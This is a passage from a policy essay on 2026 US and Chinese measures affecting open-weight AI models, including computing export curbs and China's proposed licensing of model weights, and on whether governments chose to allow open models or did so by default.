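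Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, warned after its first meeting that people can use released open models for good or "nefarious" purposes. The group had just set up committees to work on incident reporting, infrastructure protection and law enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. All three are ways to manage the risks of such models while they remain available.

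The strongest measure of the autumn was a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. It covers certain data centres outside China that rent large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. Under guidance from 1 December, some operators that already do this need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November, was behind schedule and might slip to early 2027 or later because of the curbs. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if the company lost all its overseas computing.

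This could do more to delay strong open models than anything the United States has done about the weights themselves. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls have to act at the right choke points, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it. But the effect will be uneven, because Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres than other Chinese developers do, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on Chinese chips. If even one developer releases its model on schedule, the buffer ends for everybody.

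The rule has no bearing on GPT-4-level models, which are already online and no longer take a large data centre to train.

### China's automatic licence

Since 2023, Chinese law has required companies to register AI services offered to the public and to follow strict rules on what chatbots may tell people in China. For three years, these rules left developers free to publish model weights for the rest of the world.

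On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed to add 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. Developers would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the global top ten on some measure, such as performance, use or safety

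No model released by a Chinese developer meets the first condition. ChinaTalk finds that four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, meet the second. The third, a ranking, could catch smaller models, though the draft doesn't say whose rankings count. A GPT-4-level model would meet none of the three. The Commerce Ministry also plans to remove technologies from the list as they become outdated, according to its statement, copied by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). China's plan targets the frontier even more clearly than the American restrictions do, since both the ranking and the list are meant to change over time.

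The draft makes a large exception for open models, although it otherwise resembles a containment policy. The controls don't cover technology that is already public. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the ministry promised an automatic licence for new releases, so a developer could publish as soon as it had registered. ChinaTalk points out that developers still have a reason to publish large models before the list becomes final.

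Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the draft would prohibit the export of AI technology that can generate malicious code, evade detection and attack critical infrastructure, if it meets certain technical thresholds. The automatic licence is for restricted technologies, so it would not cover prohibited technology like this. Read strictly, the draft could stop a Chinese company from publishing a model with the hacking abilities that led Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview. It is unclear how officials would apply the draft to a general-purpose model that happens to have those abilities.

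Registration has been compulsory since the day of the announcement. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, citing a social-media account run by the state broadcaster, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and went ahead with open releases within a week. The public comment period ended on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the change as a proposal on 3 December.

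Beijing benefits from the wide use of Chinese open models, so it has little reason to stop their release now. But it has started recording who publishes what, and officials could later refuse a licence that they grant automatically. Foreign users will have a steady supply of free Chinese models only as long as the ministry continues to allow their release.

### By decision or by default?

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from an organisation that campaigns for open technology, claims that Washington "debated a ban and declined it". There is good evidence that governments knowingly allowed open models. NTIA studied open weights and advised against restricting them, and the January 2025 export rule explicitly exempted them. EU law gives most open models lighter duties. California and New York each considered banning risky releases but required disclosure instead. In August 2026,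 when Kimi K3 was in the news and some officials favoured curbs, the White House left open models out of its tests.

Hedlin (2026) saw much less deliberation. Seven weeks after the August briefing, he wrote in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the question of what the US government should do about ever stronger open models had received surprisingly little attention.

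The dates support the view that governments accepted the spread of GPT-4-level models by default. Between March 2023 and the summer of 2024, no government decided whether anyone should be able to download such a model. The American order called for a study, the EU was still finishing its law, and SB 1047 concerned larger models. Four developers in three countries then published the weights of GPT-4-level models, and official advice to allow this came afterward. Governments did choose to aim their rules at the frontier, but they never separately considered the spread of GPT-4's abilities and decided it was acceptable.

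American and Chinese officials both considered restricting the stronger models of 2026, but both let developers keep publishing them. Neither decision is firm, because the American exemption is in an unpublished framework that officials have said they may extend, and the Chinese one is in a draft.
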